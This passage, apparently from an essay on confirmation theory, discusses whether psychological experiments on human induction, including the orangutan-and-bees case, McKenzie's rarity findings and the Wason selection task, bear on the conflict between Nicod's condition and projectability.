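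They need not be making a mistake. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 0.45 to the hypothesis that all insects and no other animals have the property, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that all animals have it. She gives the remaining 0.5 to the hypothesis that the property is scattered, with each kind of animal having it independently with probability 0.2. Once she learns that flies have it, the probability that bees do is 0.52/0.60, or 0.87. Learning that orangutans also have it rules out the hypothesis that only insects do. The scattered hypothesis becomes more probable, and the probability for bees falls to 0.054/0.070, or 0.77.

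Afshar and Sunehag reported finding no case of separate-object background in which projectability conflicts with intuition. The orangutan example is a good candidate, because the judgement comes from people with no stake in the dispute and a sensible prior supports it. A defender of the rule could answer that it concerns individual objects and not species, that participants who call an argument weak may mean it is badly constructed, or that the link between flies and bees is part of the prior. But the last answer gives up the claim that restricting background knowledge protects the rule from intuitive counterexamples. Reasoning by analogy is not affected, because orangutans and bees do not share the property of being insects.

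Later work found other cases in which people's judgements depend on how the premises are related. According to the diversity principle, varied evidence supports a generalisation more than uniform evidence does. Medin, Coley, Storms and Hayes predicted in 2003 that the principle would fail when otherwise different animals share a conspicuous feature that might explain the property being generalised. Polar bears and penguins, for example, belong to very different groups, but something true of both may be true only of animals in cold places. Heit and Feeney, in *Relations between premise similarity and inductive strength*, repeated the test with the same materials and found the same pattern in people's judgements of argument strength. They also collected judgements of similarity, which matter because a pair is an exception to the principle only if people see its members as different.

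### Rare cases and Nicod's condition

In an experiment published in 2000, Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen tested how people evaluate evidence for laws. McKenzie introduces the theory behind it in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* with the example of a weather forecaster in San Diego, where it rarely rains. A correct forecast of rain there is better evidence of skill than a correct forecast of sun, because someone who simply guessed that it would be sunny would often be right too.

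Suppose, for example, it rains on one day in ten and the forecaster predicts rain on one day in ten. On a given day, the probability of a correct forecast of rain is 0.1 if she is always right and 0.01 if she is guessing. The probability of a correct forecast of sunshine is 0.9 if she is always right and 0.81 if she is guessing. A correct forecast of rain is therefore 10 times as probable if she is always right as it is if she is guessing, while a correct forecast of sunshine is only 1.11 times as probable.

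The same calculation applies to a law "all P are Q" if the alternative is that P and Q are independent, with the same overall frequencies, p and q, under both hypotheses. An object that is both P and Q is then 1/q times as probable under the law as under independence, and an object that is neither is 1/(1 − p) times as probable. The object with both properties supports the law more whenever q is less than 1 − p, which is always true if each property belongs to fewer than half of all things. If each belongs to more than half, the object with neither property supports the law more.

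McKenzie and Mikkelsen's participants followed this pattern when the hypothesis was about familiar things. They tended to choose the combination of rare events as the strongest support, whether or not the hypothesis mentioned those events. When it mentioned common events, they therefore tended to choose the case in which neither occurred. For abstract hypotheses, they tended to choose whichever combination the hypothesis mentioned. McKenzie argues that choosing the mentioned combination is a reasonable default, because people usually form hypotheses about rare events. In a further experiment, he and others found that participants tended to phrase "if … then" hypotheses in terms of the rarer events.

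This result contradicts the part of Nicod's criterion that makes objects that are not P irrelevant to the law. Hempel rejected that part too. People who choose a case with neither property as the strongest support clearly don't think it irrelevant. The result also fits the usual probabilistic solution of the raven paradox, according to which a green apple seems irrelevant because most things are neither black nor ravens.

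The experiment is a weaker test of Nicod's condition. Participants chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence, so their choices don't show whether they thought the weaker one raised the law's probability. The calculation also holds the frequencies of P and Q fixed, and under that assumption an object with both properties always supports the law. Nicod's condition fails mainly when an observation changes our estimate of how common ravens or ogres are, which can't happen if the frequencies are fixed.

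In a related task, people judge how strongly two features are associated. Cases where both are present usually influence the judgement most, and cases where both are absent influence it least, although the traditional statistical measure gives both kinds of case equal weight. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, also attribute this difference to rarity, because features are more often absent than present. When the features were familiar and rarely absent, joint absence had more influence than joint presence. This task is further from Nicod's condition, because a black shoe counts against an association between ravens and blackness but is compatible with the law that all ravens are black.

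The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task bears more directly on the conflict between Nicod's condition and projectability. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. Only the vowel and the odd number could reveal an exception, but McKenzie reports that typically fewer than 10% of participants choose exactly those two. The most common choice is the vowel and the even number.

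Turning over the even number is like examining a black object to see whether it is a raven. The object can't be an exception to the law, but by Nicod's condition it supports the law if it is a raven. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that turning over this card can be informative if the four cards are a sample from a larger population in which vowels and even numbers are rare. In the calculation above, a vowel behind a known even number is again 1/q times as probable if the law is true.

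Someone who applies this reasoning to ravens will violate projectability. Suppose that a tenth of all things are ravens and a fifth are black, and that two hypotheses start out equally probable: that all ravens are black, and that being a raven is independent of being black. The reasoner knows that one object is black and another is not. When she learns that the black object is a raven, the probability that the other is a raven falls from 0.05 to 0.017. If people choose the even number for Oaksford and Chater's reason, their intuitions agree with Nicod's condition in exactly the situation where Afshar and Sunehag prefer projectability. But this is weak evidence, because people may just be choosing the cards that the rule mentions.

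### All birds, or a typical bird?

Afshar and Sunehag conjectured that people accept Nicod's condition because they confuse "every raven" with "any raven". Another of Osherson's findings gives this idea some support. Participants considered the inference from robins to all birds stronger than the inference from robins to ostriches. If they were judging the probability of each conclusion, their judgements were incoherent, because any property that all birds have must also be a property of ostriches.

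One explanation is that they understood "all birds" as a statement about typical birds, which robins resemble and ostriches do not. Someone who reads "all ravens are black" this way will treat a black raven as evidence about a typical raven. This is reasoning by analogy, and it does not depend on how many ravens there are. People make similar errors with familiar categories, sometimes accepting a general statement while doubting a more specific one that follows from it.

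On a more charitable reading, participants were judging how much the evidence raised each probability. If the evidence about robins raises the probability of the conclusion about all birds from 0.1 to 0.5, and that of the conclusion about ostriches from 0.4 to 0.6, the first rises more but remains less probable. The finding supports the conjecture only if participants were judging the final probabilities. A better test would tell participants that an old ogre has been found, then ask separately whether this makes another ogre more likely to be old and whether it makes it more likely that every ogre is old. If Afshar and Sunehag are right, many people will answer yes to both questions, then withdraw the second answer when someone explains the difference.

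### Do people's intuitions count?

Experiments like these show which inferences people find natural, but a natural inference can be bad. In another study by Nisbett and colleagues, 157 students advised a school-leaver called David on his choice of college. His friends at one college liked it and his friends at the other had many complaints, but after visiting each for a day he had the opposite impressions. In one version of the story, he chose at random what to see on his visits. This made his impressions better evidence, but it also reminded the students how small his sample was. In that version, 56% advised him to follow his own impressions, compared with 74% in the other. When other students compared the two versions side by side, most of those with a preference correctly judged that the random visits gave better evidence.

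Intuitions also vary with education. Nisbett's group describe an experiment in which people explained why a diner who had a superb first meal at a restaurant was disappointed on returning. University students without statistical training almost never suggested that the first meal might have been unusually good by chance, unless the story mentioned a random choice from the menu. More than 80% of the explanations from scientists with doctorates raised this possibility. Culture may also matter, because some standard findings about category-based induction are robust among American students but do not appear in certain other populations.

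Hempel would have taken these results as confirmation that feelings of conviction are no guide to logic. But someone who defends projectability because it seems right cannot dismiss the data so easily. Afshar and Sunehag ask whether Nicod's condition violates other "intuitively acceptable" rules, so which rules people accept matters to their argument. The data matter even more for Maher, because he relies on competent speakers. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further and argued that when experimenters find people reasoning badly, the experimenters may have the wrong rules.

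Nisbett's group replied to such critics that some participants recognised the statistical principle in each problem, and that training made such answers more common, which suggests that the others lacked knowledge. This reply is convincing for the effect of sample size, because mathematicians can prove that larger random samples are more reliable, but less so for projectability across known differences, where no comparable proof exists. Statistical training would not provide independent evidence of the correct answer there either, because students learn it largely from examples of random draws from a single population, for which projectability already holds.

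A defender of projectability can reject a common intuition if she can explain what misleads people, as the experimenters could with David's random visits. For the flies and the orangutans, she would have to find an error in people's reasoning even though a coherent prior can reproduce it.
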